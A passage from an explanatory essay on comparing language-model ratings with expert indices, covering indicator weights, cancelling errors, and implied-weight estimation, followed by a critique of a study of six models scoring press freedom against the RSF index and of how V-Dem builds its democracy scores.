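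But choosing among the eight was the hard part. Within that group, any bullet that is better on stopping power is worse on harm, so the two ratings rank the bullets in opposite orders. The condition that the indicators correlate positively can therefore hold for the whole list but fail among the options people argue about.

Correlation also ignores absolute levels, as the earlier example of a model that rated every country 20 points too low showed. Dawes faced a similar complaint from critics who wanted to count the consequences of each wrong diagnosis or rejected applicant. He replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places wants the best 20 applicants, so it needs only their order. That reply is fair for admissions, but order isn't enough to tell whether a model would call a country's press "satisfactory" or "problematic".

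*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares language models' scores with people's. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, the correlation is relatively high, but the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread, is much lower. A small average gap between scores doesn't show that a model can tell good summaries from bad ones. If people's ratings are all close to 4 out of 5, a model that gives every summary a 4 will have a small average gap.

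### Errors that cancel

So far, the model has had the right scores but the wrong weights. A model can also get the scores wrong and still arrive at the right totals. In this invented example, an index weights three indicators equally, and the model mixes up the scores for law and safety.

| | Law: index / model | Safety: index / model | Economy: index / model | Total: index / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
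| Country P | 80 / 40 | 40 / 80 | 90 / 90 | 70 / 70 |
| Country Q | 40 / 80 | 80 / 40 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Country R | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 |

The model's totals have a correlation of 1 with the index's, and the mean absolute difference is 0. But its scores for law and for safety each have a correlation of −1 with the index's. An editor in P who relied on the model would worry about the courts instead of the danger on the street.

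Less regular errors can also cancel. Suppose a model's score on each of five indicators contains a random error as large as the real differences between countries. On any single indicator, its scores correlate with the index's at 0.71. For the total, the correlation is 0.89, because errors in different directions partly cancel while the real scores, which correlate at 0.7 across indicators, mostly reinforce one another. Adding more indicators would raise the correlation further without making the model's scores on any of them more accurate.

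The same happens with human readers. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on 16 criteria. The ICC for the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total score but only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Essays by language models scored 18 points out of 100 higher than those by school students, and spelling and appropriate register accounted for 45% of that gap. The school students scored higher on creativity of content, which the more reliable total does not show. However, those creativity scores are weak evidence of who was more creative because the readers agreed so little on them.

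### Testing one indicator at a time

Comparing the model's scores with the index on each indicator separately would expose a model that mixed up law and safety. It would also show what kind of disagreement causes a poor match. If a model's scores match the experts' on law, safety and the economy but not on the total, the difference is probably in the weights.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two responses in 50,013 cases and compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Two models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

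These averages somewhat overstate how much the models agree. Cao and colleagues left out two models that tended to favour a response because of its position, and counted an attribute only when each model gave the same answer with the responses in either order, which removes many close calls. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When two models chose different winners, they agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, so part of their disagreement was about facts.

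Comparing each indicator separately can also mislead, because a general impression of each country can produce good results on every indicator. If the five indicators correlate with one another at 0.7, a model that scored each country's underlying quality and used that score for all five would correlate with each indicator at √0.7, or about 0.84. Researchers can check for this by subtracting each country's average from its five scores, in both the model's data and the index's, and comparing the remainders. This tests whether the model's scores reflect differences within a country, such as laws that are better than its safety record. If the model gave each country the same score on all five indicators, its remainders would all be zero.

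### Pairs on which the indicators conflict

Researchers who have only the model's overall judgements can still learn about its weights by testing it on conflicting pairs, in which each country scores higher than the other on at least one component. In the remaining pairs, one country scores at least as high on every component, so any positive weights would give the same ranking. These pairs made up about 70% of the total in the 2004 Human Development Index. A model that ranked all of them correctly and guessed at random on the rest would agree with the index on about 85% of pairs, for a Kendall correlation of 0.70. Testing it only on the conflicting pairs would reveal the guessing, because it would agree with the index on about half of them.

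Each conflicting pair also limits what the model's weights can be. Suppose an index has only two indicators, safety and law, and country A scores 90 for safety and 40 for law. A model that ranks A above a country with 63 on both must give safety a weight above 0.46. If it also ranks A below a country with 50 for safety and 85 for law, the weight must be below 0.53. A few well-chosen pairs can narrow the range quickly. If the answers contradict each other, the model doesn't have fixed weights, at least not on those scales.

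### Estimating a model's implied weights

With enough overall judgements from the model, researchers can use regression to find the weighted sum of the indicators that best reproduces its scores. These implied weights describe how the model behaves and needn't correspond to any calculation inside it.

*Autorubric* (2026) tests the method on exam marks, where a marking scheme sets the true weights. On three of four questions, regression explained at least 98.5% of the variance in students' totals and recovered weights close to the scheme's one or two points per criterion. On the fourth, it explained only 54%. The graders had given 13 students full marks without crediting them with any criterion, and had adjusted many other totals by hand. A poor fit like this suggests that the scorer wasn't adding up the criteria.

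Such a regression works poorly on data from real countries. When safety, law and wealth rise together, very different weights reproduce the same scores nearly as well. It is even harder to work out the weights from a single correlation. Waller, in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (2008), notes that with three or more variables, any set of weights other than the best-fitting one belongs to an infinite family that fits equally well. In the example of five uncorrelated indicators, a model that puts a weight of 0.6 on safety correlates with the index at 0.71, and so does a model that puts 0.6 on the economy, but the two models correlate with each other at only 0.38.

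Invented cases solve this problem because researchers can combine the scores however they like. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built 10,800 freelancer profiles from every combination of attributes such as skills, experience and daily rate, so no attribute was correlated with another. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each profile out of ten for each of 16 projects. A weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in its 172,800 ratings, and a more flexible method that allowed for interactions explained only 93%. Relative to its rating of a strong candidate, the model took off 2.25 points for too little experience, 1.2 for no record on the platform and 0.7 for unrelated skills.

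As with the choice experiments described earlier, such figures depend on the range of values tested. The inexperienced freelancers had one year of experience where the project asked for five, and the penalty would presumably have been smaller for someone with four. The penalties also varied with how the researchers asked. The model relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics when it compared candidates side by side than when it rated them one at a time.

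Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving human recruiters the same profiles, which would give two sets of weights on the same scales. The design would suit a press freedom index too. Experts and models could rate invented countries described only by their indicator scores, so a model couldn't use published rankings it had memorized. But the model might weigh a table of scores quite differently from a country it has read about.

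Cao and colleagues estimated implied weights for all 21 of their models. When they split the data in half, each model's two sets of weights agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. One version of Google's Gemma gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more to empathy than to correctness.

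They then kept the models' attribute judgements and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset. On new cases, agreement with those labels rose for every model, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. So a model can look misaligned partly because it weights the attributes differently. The new weights aren't necessarily better, since they are just the ones that best reproduce the labels. The preferred responses tended to be longer in one dataset and shorter in another.

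### The range of agreement over admissible weights

When informed people would defend different weights, a single agreement figure makes the published weights look like the only possible ones. Researchers can instead report the lowest and highest agreement across all the weights experts would accept. Suppose an index scores four countries on safety and law, and experts accept any weight on safety from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on law. Researchers would then report the model's lowest and highest agreement with the index over that range.

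| | Safety | Law | Total, safety at 0.3 | Total, safety at 0.5 | Total, safety at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Country B | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Country C | 35 | 80 | 66.5 | 57.5 | 48.5 |
| Country D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The published index uses equal weights and ranks the countries ABCD. Model 1 gives the same order, model 2 gives BACD, and model 3 gives ADBC. As the weight on safety rises, the index's order changes three times, at weights of about 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46. The next table shows how many of the six pairs each model puts in the same order as the index.

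| Weight on safety | Order in the index | Model 1 (ABCD) | Model 2 (BACD) | Model 3 (ADBC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.38 | CBAD | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.38 to 0.42 | BCAD | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.42 to 0.46 | BACD | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.46 to 0.70 | ABCD | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Lowest and highest** | | **3 and 6** | **4 and 6** | **1 and 4** |

Model 1's order matches the published index exactly, while model 2's contains a mistake by that standard. But model 2's order is exactly right for an expert who gives safety a weight of 0.45, and in the worst case it does better than model 1. Anyone who calls model 1 aligned and model 2 slightly misaligned is taking the index builders' side in a dispute among experts.

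Model 3 agrees with the index on at most four pairs under any admissible weights, because it ranks D above B and C even though D is worse than both on both indicators. A low maximum is strong evidence against a model, because agreement stays low whichever admissible weights are used. A low minimum is weaker evidence, because the model may disagree only with experts at one end of the range.

Checking only the corners of the admissible set is enough to compare one pair of countries, but not to measure agreement over a whole ranking. Model 2's best result is 6, at weights between 0.42 and 0.46, but checking only 0.3 and 0.7 would give 4 and 5. Researchers can work out every point at which the order changes when there are two indicators, but they would usually need a computer search when there are more.

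### How well experts agree with each other

How good a correlation of 0.8 with an index is depends on how closely experts agree with one another. If they agree almost perfectly, it is poor. One way to take this into account is to replace one of the experts with a model and check whether agreement within the group falls. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) does this for students' written answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a language model didn't lower the group's agreement. Testing each criterion separately also identifies the other 12, whereas a total score hides differences between criteria.

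Another test compares how much the model differs from the experts with how much the experts differ from each other. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that on one computer-science exam, the best AI grader differed from the human consensus by about 1.6 points on average. Every pair of human graders except the closest differed by more than that.

An AI can agree with the graders' average more closely than the graders agree with each other without being more accurate than they are, because averaging removes some of the noise. Suppose two graders and an AI all make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two graders' scores has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the difference between the AI's score and their average has one of √1.5, or 1.22. The AI therefore appears 13% closer, even though its errors are as large as a human grader's.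 A fairer test would compare the AI with one grader at a time, or compare each human with the average of the others.

Noise in the experts' scores also limits how high a model's correlation should be. Suppose two equally good panels score the same countries independently, and their totals correlate at 0.8. A model that reproduced everything the panels' scores have in common, and none of either panel's errors, would correlate with each panel at √0.8, or about 0.89. If a model correlates with one panel's published scores at 0.97, it must be reproducing some of that panel's errors. The most likely explanation is that it learned the scores in training. Comparing it with the other panel would help show whether it did, if that panel's scores are unpublished.

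## When a model disagrees with the index: the press freedom study

In early 2025, Loaiza and colleagues gave six language models RSF's press freedom questionnaire. All six scored most countries lower than RSF's experts had, and the gap was largest for the freest countries. The researchers call this misalignment and conclude that the models underestimate press freedom. That is one possible explanation, but the gap could also come from the index's weights, how the models used the answer options, or errors in RSF's own scores.

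### What the models answered

The researchers tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B from China, Mistral Large from France and Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates. Newer models have replaced all six, and no later study appears to have repeated the test with the newer models.

Each model answered 117 questions about each of 180 countries, or 21,060 in all. The researchers put the country's name in front of RSF's wording ("In Uruguay, ...") and told the model to reply with only a letter. On a question with five options, the best answer scored 100 and the others 75, 50, 25 and 0. The researchers combined the answers using RSF's equal weights and compared the results with RSF's 2024 scores.

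| Model | Countries scored below the index | Average gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 | −0.19 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 | −0.33 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 | −0.67 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 | −0.36 |
| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 | −0.18 |

The study's abstract gives the range in the first column as 71% to 93%, which leaves out ChatGPT and Gemini.

The slope is how much the gap changes with each extra point on the index. Falcon's regression line runs from a gap of +0.9 for a country that RSF scores at 30 to −36 for one it scores at 85. DeepSeek's runs from −0.9 to −10.6 over the same range.

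Most of the models also seemed to favour the country where their developer is based. DeepSeek scored China about 20 points higher than RSF did.

The low scores don't depend on one way of asking the questions. The researchers shuffled the answer options twice for 22 countries, and all six models still averaged below the index. Regression lines for open-ended answers also imply average gaps between about −11.5 and −23. The size of each model's gap is less stable. With open-ended answers, DeepSeek's gap grew from −6 to about −13 and Gemini's from −17 to about −23, while Falcon's shrank from −17 to about −11.5.

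### Whether other weights could close the gap

If a model scores a country at m1 to m5 on the five indicators and RSF scores it at x1 to x5, the gap between the totals is

gap = w1(m1 − x1) + w2(m2 − x2) + ... + w5(m5 − x5)

If the model's scores are lower on all five indicators, every bracket is negative, so no positive weights can make the gap positive. This is dominance again, but between two sets of scores for one country. If the model's scores are lower on some indicators and higher on others, the sign of the gap depends on the weights. The table below shows the gaps for three invented countries. The last column gives the highest total gap possible with weights between 0.1 and 0.4.

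| | Political | Legal | Economic | Sociocultural | Safety | Gap, equal weights | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | −30 | −25 | −20 | −15 | +10 | −16 | −8 |
| Country Y | −20 | −10 | −5 | +5 | +15 | −3 | +4 |
| Country Z | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2.2 |

Y and Z have the same gap under equal weights. Someone who cares most about safety and social pressure could say the model overrates press freedom in Y, but nobody could say that about Z, whatever their priorities. X has mixed signs too, but its gap is so large that only an extreme weight on safety would reverse it.

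Loaiza and colleagues don't print the gaps for each indicator, so the paper doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's 97% are like Z and how many are like Y. Anyone with the models' answers could easily check this, because RSF publishes all five indicator scores for every country.

The average gaps do limit what different weights could explain. Suppose each weight must stay between 0.1 and 0.4, and two indicators have equally favourable gaps. For new weights to remove ChatGPT's average gap, the model would have to overrate countries by 17 points on average on those two indicators and underrate them by 39 on the other three. That is hard to believe of a model answering similar questions about the same countries. For DeepSeek the figures are only 6 and 13, so different weights might well remove its gap.

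The sign test covers the weights on the five indicators but not those on the questions within each indicator. A model can score a country lower than the experts do on law overall and still give more favorable answers on some of the 25 legal questions, so a different weighting of those questions could reverse the result for law. Nobody outside RSF can check this, because RSF promises in its invitation to experts for the 2024 edition never to publish their answers.

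The study's regressions don't test the weights either. The main one has 6,300 rows, one for each combination of 180 countries, five indicators and seven sets of scores (six models and RSF). Each indicator has the same number of rows and so counts for a fifth of the average, which repeats the equal weighting. The researchers say they also reran the regression without the safety indicator, which amounts to giving safety a weight of zero and the others 0.25 each. They report that the results didn't change, but the appendix doesn't include the figures.

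### The missing abuse count

Loaiza and colleagues dropped the safety indicator because they couldn't fully reproduce it without RSF's count of abuses. They expect that including the count would have lowered the models' scores and widened the gap, since the count records dangers to reporters.

For many countries, leaving out the abuse score would have lowered the model's total. RSF's *Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse* (2022) defines the abuse score as 100/(1 + x), where x is 0.15 times the weighted number of abuses, divided by the logarithm of the population. A country with no recorded abuses therefore has an abuse score of 100. If the experts' answers on safety come to 70, its safety score is (2/3 × 70) + (1/3 × 100) = 80. A model that gave exactly the same answers as the experts would get 70 for safety, and its total would be two points below the index.

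A single murder in a country of ten million people makes x equal to 2.14 and cuts the abuse score to 32. With the same answers, RSF's safety score is 57, and the model's total is 2.5 points above the index. Leaving out the count can therefore raise or lower the model's total relative to the index.

Leaving out the count of abuses must have lowered the models' totals by less than 3.3 points on average. *RSF downgrades global press freedom index to all-time low* (Maher, 2025) reports that safety scores averaged 66.6 worldwide in 2024. If no country had recorded any abuses, the experts' answers on safety would have had to average about 50 to produce that figure, and leaving out the count would have lowered the totals by 3.3 points. The true effect must be smaller, since many countries did record abuses. The missing count therefore explains at most a fifth of ChatGPT's gap, though it could explain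 more than half of DeepSeek's.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Roberto Rigobon, one of the four researchers behind the press freedom study, had already worked on a similar problem in finance. Agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record often give the same company widely different scores. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies to find out why.

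Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement between rating agencies into three parts. Scope is disagreement about which attributes to include, such as whether a rating covers lobbying. Measurement is disagreement about how to score the same attribute, and weight is disagreement about how much that attribute counts. Because the agencies use different indicators, the researchers first sorted the indicators into common categories, then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings. They attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight.

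A similar split works for a model and an index. Suppose both include an indicator, the model scores it at m with a weight of w, and the index scores it at x with a weight of v. The difference between their contributions to the totals is

wm − vx = (w + v)/2 × (m − x) + (w − v) × (m + x)/2

where the first part is measurement and the second is weight. If a model gives law a score of 60 and a weight of 0.5, and an index gives it 80 and 0.3, the model's total gains 30 points from law and the index's gains 24. Measurement contributes 0.4 × (−20) = −8 to the difference and weight contributes 0.2 × 70 = +14. The model thinks worse of the country's laws, yet law adds more to its total. Anything that only one side includes counts as scope.

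In the press freedom study, w and v are equal, so the weight part is zero. The scope part is the abuse count, which accounts for at most 3.3 of ChatGPT's 16.8 points. The rest, at least 13.5 points, comes from measurement.

The zero comes from the study's design and doesn't show how the models themselves would weight the indicators. The 6% for ESG ratings describes how six agencies rate companies, so it doesn't show this either.

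"Misalignment" in this study therefore means that a model gave lower marks than RSF's experts did on the same questions. The lower marks could come from factual errors, a stricter standard or a different use of the answer options, but they can't come from giving more weight to safety or less to law.

Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. A model or an RSF expert could do the same with countries. If a model had a negative overall view of a country, it would score the country low on all five indicators. The gap would then remain whatever the weights, but the five low scores would repeat one judgement, so they would be weaker evidence than five separate judgements.

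### How the answer options affect the scores

An average gap of 16.8 points is about two-thirds of one step on a five-option question. A model would produce this gap if it chose "Yes, somewhat" on two out of every three questions where the experts chose "Yes, completely". Whether "somewhat" is too harsh depends on how the model and the experts each interpret "completely".

RSF's experts may not all apply the same standard. RSF selects each of them for their knowledge of a specific country, so an expert in one country may call a licensing process completely transparent when an expert elsewhere would call the same process only somewhat transparent. V-Dem, the democracy project, has the same problem, and Denney and DiGiuseppe note that its statistical model adjusts for differences in how experts use the scale. RSF describes no such adjustment in its notes on method. An AI model asked about all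 180 countries may apply a more uniform standard, which could explain some of its disagreement with the index.

The middle option on some questions is "No opinion", which scores 50. Suppose a model picks it on a fifth of the questions and agrees with the experts on the rest. A country that the experts score at 85 would get 78 from the model, and one they score at 30 would get 34. The slope would be −0.2, about the same as ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's, even though the model judged free and unfree countries in the same way. But the average gap would be about one point, because the average index score is close to 50. The study doesn't report how often the models chose this option.

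The dates don't quite match either. RSF's 2024 edition describes 2023, but the models answered in early 2025, and most of the questions gave no year. RSF reported a decline in press freedom, with its average score falling from 55.9 in the 2024 edition to 54.7 in the next. A model with more recent information could therefore rate countries about a point lower on average and still be right.

### Whether the models are harsher on free countries

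The study's most striking claim is that the models underrate the countries with the most press freedom more than they underrate others. This claim rests on the slopes, which are confusingly labeled "LLM Scores" in the table. The label suggests that the researchers compared each gap with the model's own score, but the equation in the paper uses RSF's score.

The averages confirm the equation. A regression line always passes through the averages, so a model's average gap equals the intercept plus the slope times the average score. Solving for the average score gives 56.6 for DeepSeek (−5.58 = 4.445 − 0.177 × 56.6) and 56 or 57 for the other five models. These values are close to RSF's 2024 average of 55.9, while the models' own averages were between about 39 and 50.

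The researchers calculate each gap by subtracting RSF's score from the model's score, then compare the gap with RSF's score, so an error in RSF's score affects both numbers. If RSF's experts score a country five points too high, the country looks freer than it is, and the model's score for it looks five points too low. If they score it too low, both effects reverse. Errors in the index alone can therefore make a model look harsher on freer countries.

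Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, warned medical researchers that the same readings can support opposite conclusions, depending on which method they treat as the standard. In 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one taken at the finger and one at the arm, the finger reading minus the arm reading tended to fall as arm pressure rose (a correlation of −0.14) and to rise as finger pressure rose (+0.44). Bland and Altman recommend comparing the difference with the average of the two readings, which gave a correlation of +0.17.

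When two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the slope against the standard is r − 1, even if the difference has no relation to the average of the two scores. To see whether this applies to the press freedom study, one needs the spread of each model's scores, which can be recovered from the slope b and the share of variance explained, R²:

variance of model / variance of index = (1 + b)² + b²(1 − R²)/R²

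Five of the six models have standard deviations within 7% of the index's, while Falcon's is 18% smaller. Each model's correlation with the index is (1 + b) divided by the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the index's.

| Model | Correlation with index | Slope expected with equal spreads | Slope reported | Correlation of gap with average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
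| Gemini | 0.64 | −0.36 | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Falcon | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.21 |
| Qwen | 0.64 | −0.36 | −0.36 | +0.01 |
| Mistral | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.79 | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.07 |

The reported slopes are close to what imperfect correlation alone would produce. On Bland and Altman's measure, only Falcon shows much of the tendency that Loaiza and colleagues describe, and four of the six models show a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

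The researchers could fairly reply that they should compare the gaps with RSF's index because it is their benchmark. If the index contained no error, the slopes would mean that the models respond too weakly to differences in press freedom. But if a fifth of the variation in RSF's scores were error, a model with no tendency of its own would still show a slope of −0.2. That would account for all of ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's slopes and more than half of Gemini's, Qwen's and Mistral's, but less than a third of Falcon's. RSF keeps its experts' individual answers private, so outsiders can't estimate the error from how much the experts disagree.

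The slopes also mix differences between countries with differences between indicators, because each model's regression has 895 rows, one for each of five indicators in 179 countries (its home country is left out). Worldwide, RSF's scores for 2024 averaged 66.6 for safety but only 46.4 for the economic context. A model that gave each country the correct total but the same score on all five indicators would, on average, be too low on safety and too high on the economic context, so its score minus RSF's would tend to fall as RSF's score rose. If country averages had a standard deviation of 16 points, and indicators varied around them with a standard deviation of 8, the slope would be −64/(256 + 64) = −0.2, even though the model underrated no country overall.

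The study's pooled slope for all six models is −0.25, which it describes as country-level. The six separate slopes average −0.34. One would expect a difference in this direction if part of the steeper slopes came from the indicators.

Other weights could also change the slope for country totals. The slope is certain to keep its sign only if the gap on each indicator tends to fall as the index score on every indicator rises. Checking this takes 25 comparisons, none of which the study reports.

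Loaiza and colleagues suggest that models are harsh on free countries because their training data may contain more criticism of those countries. Journalists in free countries can report on threats to their own freedom, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and the closest comparable evidence is against it. When Weidmann and colleagues gave V-Dem's questions on democracy to GPT-4o, it scored about 80% of countries lower than the experts had. But it matched the experts almost perfectly where they agreed with one another, which was mostly in rich democracies such as Denmark and Switzerland. If critical news coverage made models harsh on free countries, GPT-4o should have scored those countries lower too.

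Their other model, Llama 3.1, scored 97% of countries higher than the experts did, so scoring lower than experts isn't a general tendency of language models. Averaging the two models' scores brought the gap with the experts close to zero. The questions covered much more than the press, so these results don't rule out a separate effect for press freedom.

### Home countries

The study measures home bias by comparing a model's gap for its home country with its gaps for other countries, and it gives two sets of figures.

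| Model and home country | Home bias, main text | Home bias, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, China | 11.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen, China | 9.2 | – |
| Gemini, United States | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT, United States | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Falcon, United Arab Emirates | 1.9 | 18.0 |
| Mistral, France | 2.3 | −2.9 |

The two columns differ even on whether Mistral favours France, and the caption of the paper's chart matches the appendix. The most likely reason is that the appendix figures don't adjust for the slope of the regression line. Falcon's average gap is −16.6, but its regression line predicts +0.9 for any country with an index score of 30, which is 17.5 points more favourable. The Emirates score low on the index, so Falcon could be giving nearly all of the 18 points to any country with a similar score.

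The adjustment works in the other direction for France. The appendix implies that Mistral scored France 14.8 points below the index. Mistral's line predicts a gap that large for a country with an index score of 65. France's score is well above 65, so Mistral marked France down less than it did similar countries, which fits the positive figure in the main text.

DeepSeek's figures don't fit this explanation. Its score for China was about 21 points above RSF's, and its line predicts a gap of roughly zero for a country scoring 25, so the adjusted figure should be about 21, not 11.5. On any of these numbers, DeepSeek's score for China is very favourable, and no reasonable weights would change that. For weights between 0.1 and 0.4 to remove the gap, the model would have to underrate China by 21 points on two indicators and overrate it by 49 on the other three.

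To show that a model favours its own country, researchers also need to compare its scores for that country with those of foreign models. This comparison supports the claim for China, since both Chinese models scored it much more favourably than the Western models did, and Gemini and Falcon scored it unfavourably. The evidence is weaker for the United States because Qwen, a Chinese model, also scored it favourably. The favourable scores from ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore reflect a view of American press freedom that is not specific to American models.

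### Criticism of the index

All these comparisons treat RSF's scores as the standard. In its letter to its experts, RSF calls the index "a vital advocacy tool for putting pressure on governments". An organisation can campaign on an issue and still measure it carefully, but outsiders can't fully check RSF's measurements because it chooses the experts and keeps their answers private. Writing about the index before its 2022 redesign, DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster DW, also noted that RSF received money from the French government. RSF stressed that only 20% of its income came from public institutions.

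Another criticism comes from Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), which accepts that RSF is an indispensable watchdog but argues that a ranking can unintentionally reflect a particular vision of the world, often a Western one. If RSF's experts were too generous to Western countries, which hold most of the top places, an accurate model would appear to underrate those countries, a pattern like the one Loaiza and colleagues found. This possibility could be tested, but the article's criticism is not evidence that any particular score is wrong.

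Loaiza and colleagues tried to validate the index by comparing it with surveys of how many people trust most news. For 2024 they found a positive relationship, but the index explained only 9% of the variation in trust across 41 countries. They had first removed four outliers, including Kenya and Nigeria, where trust is high although press freedom scores are low. Trust is also a poor test of freedom, since people may trust a press that the government controls. In Hong Kong, which they also excluded, 55% of people trusted the news, while RSF scored its press freedom at 43 out of 100.

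The researchers acknowledge that they used only one benchmark and that another measure of press freedom might give different results. A later edition of the same index could also change the results. RSF (2026) reports that the index's average fell again after 2025 and is now the lowest in its 25-year history. A model that repeated its early-2025 answers would therefore now be closer to the experts on average.

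## When several expert indices measure the same thing: democracy scores

The press freedom study used only one index, but democracy researchers have several to choose from. The best known, from V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity, give some countries very different scores, so a language model that matches one of them exactly can't match the others.

### From coders' answers to an indicator

V-Dem aims to have five experts, whom it calls coders, independently answer each question about a country. About 85% of the coders are academics, and about two-thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*).

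Many of the questions leave room for interpretation. One, on freedom from political killings, has five answers, numbered 0 to 4. Answer 2, "somewhat respected", means occasional killings, and answer 3, "mostly respected", means a few isolated cases. Two coders who know about the same killings could reasonably choose different answers.

V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model instead of a simple average, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out in full. It assumes that each country has a true level, z, of whatever the question asks about. A coder perceives z with some random error, then picks an answer using personal thresholds. The probability that a coder gives answer k is

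F((τk − z)/σ) − F((τk−1 − z)/σ)

where τk−1 and τk are the levels at which answer k begins and ends for that coder, σ is the typical size of the coder's errors, and F is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a country's true level is 0.6. Coder A gives answer 3 for levels from 0.3 to 1.2, while coder B, who is stricter, gives answer 2 for levels from 0 to 1. If neither makes an error, A answers 3 and B answers 2, even though they agree about the country's level. The statistical model can attribute this gap to their different thresholds. It also accounts for differences in reliability. If A's σ is 0.5, A gives answer 3 with a probability of 0.61, but if A's σ is 2, the probability is only 0.18. An unreliable coder's answer is consistent with a wide range of true levels, so it has less effect on the country's score.

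If every coder rated only one country, there would be no way to tell whether a low score came from a strict coder or a bad government. V-Dem therefore asks some coders to rate a second country and many to rate short descriptions of invented ones. A coder who gives an invented country lower marks than others do is probably strict. There are too few of these comparisons to determine every threshold, so the statistical model also assumes that coders' thresholds don't differ too much.

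V-Dem reports each score with an interval that has a 68% chance of containing the true level. It is confident that two scores differ when their intervals don't overlap. Anyone who tests a language model against these scores should allow a similar margin before calling its answer wrong.

### From indicators to an index

V-Dem publishes five democracy indices, so "agreement with V-Dem" could mean agreement with any of them. The basic one, the Electoral Democracy Index, has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression.

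Suffrage is the share of adults who have the right to vote, and a set of rules determines the score for elected officials. For each of the other three components, V-Dem chooses indicators on theoretical grounds and combines them by factor analysis, which estimates the single underlying quality that best explains why the indicators rise and fall together. V-Dem (2026) publishes a "uniqueness" score for each indicator, which is the share of its variation that this quality does not explain.

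Factor analysis weights indicators by how strongly they correlate with each other in the data, not by how important they are. If vote buying varied independently of other election problems, it would have little influence on the score for clean elections, however much it damaged elections.

V-Dem's researchers chose the last step themselves. With E for elected officials, S for suffrage, C for clean elections, A for association and X for expression, all from 0 to 1, the formula is

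index = ½(E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4) + ½(E × S × C × A × X)

The first half is a weighted average, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The second is a product, which is close to zero if any component is. Coppedge and colleagues justify multiplying on the grounds that voting rights mean little if the government rigs the count. They also see a case for adding, because a country that denies some people the vote is less undemocratic if those people can still protest and organise, as in Switzerland before 1971, than if they can't, as in Italy under Mussolini. They give the two halves equal weight because they have "no strong reason to prefer" one to the other.

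These three invented countries show how much depends on that choice.

| | E | S | C | A | X | Average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Limited freedoms | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Few voters | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The country where only 15% of adults can vote ranks first on the average but second on the product and on the index. It also scores above 0.5, roughly the point where, according to Coppedge and colleagues, people start to call a country an electoral democracy.

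Some of the stipulated numbers look like estimates. To build the Liberal Democracy Index, V-Dem raises the electoral score to the power of 1.585 before combining it with a liberal score, which covers civil liberties and checks on the government. V-Dem chose this exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score would get 0.5 overall.

Coppedge and colleagues also tried other formulas for the electoral index, including a pure average, a pure product and an average that gave suffrage six times the weight of the other components. All had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the official version, because most of the components are strongly correlated. But their average scores differ, and formulas that rely more on multiplication give scores closer to zero. The country with limited freedoms would be a democracy under the average but far from one under the product.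 Correlating a language model's scores with the index could hardly distinguish these formulas, though they would give different counts of the world's democracies.

### How Freedom House and Polity differ

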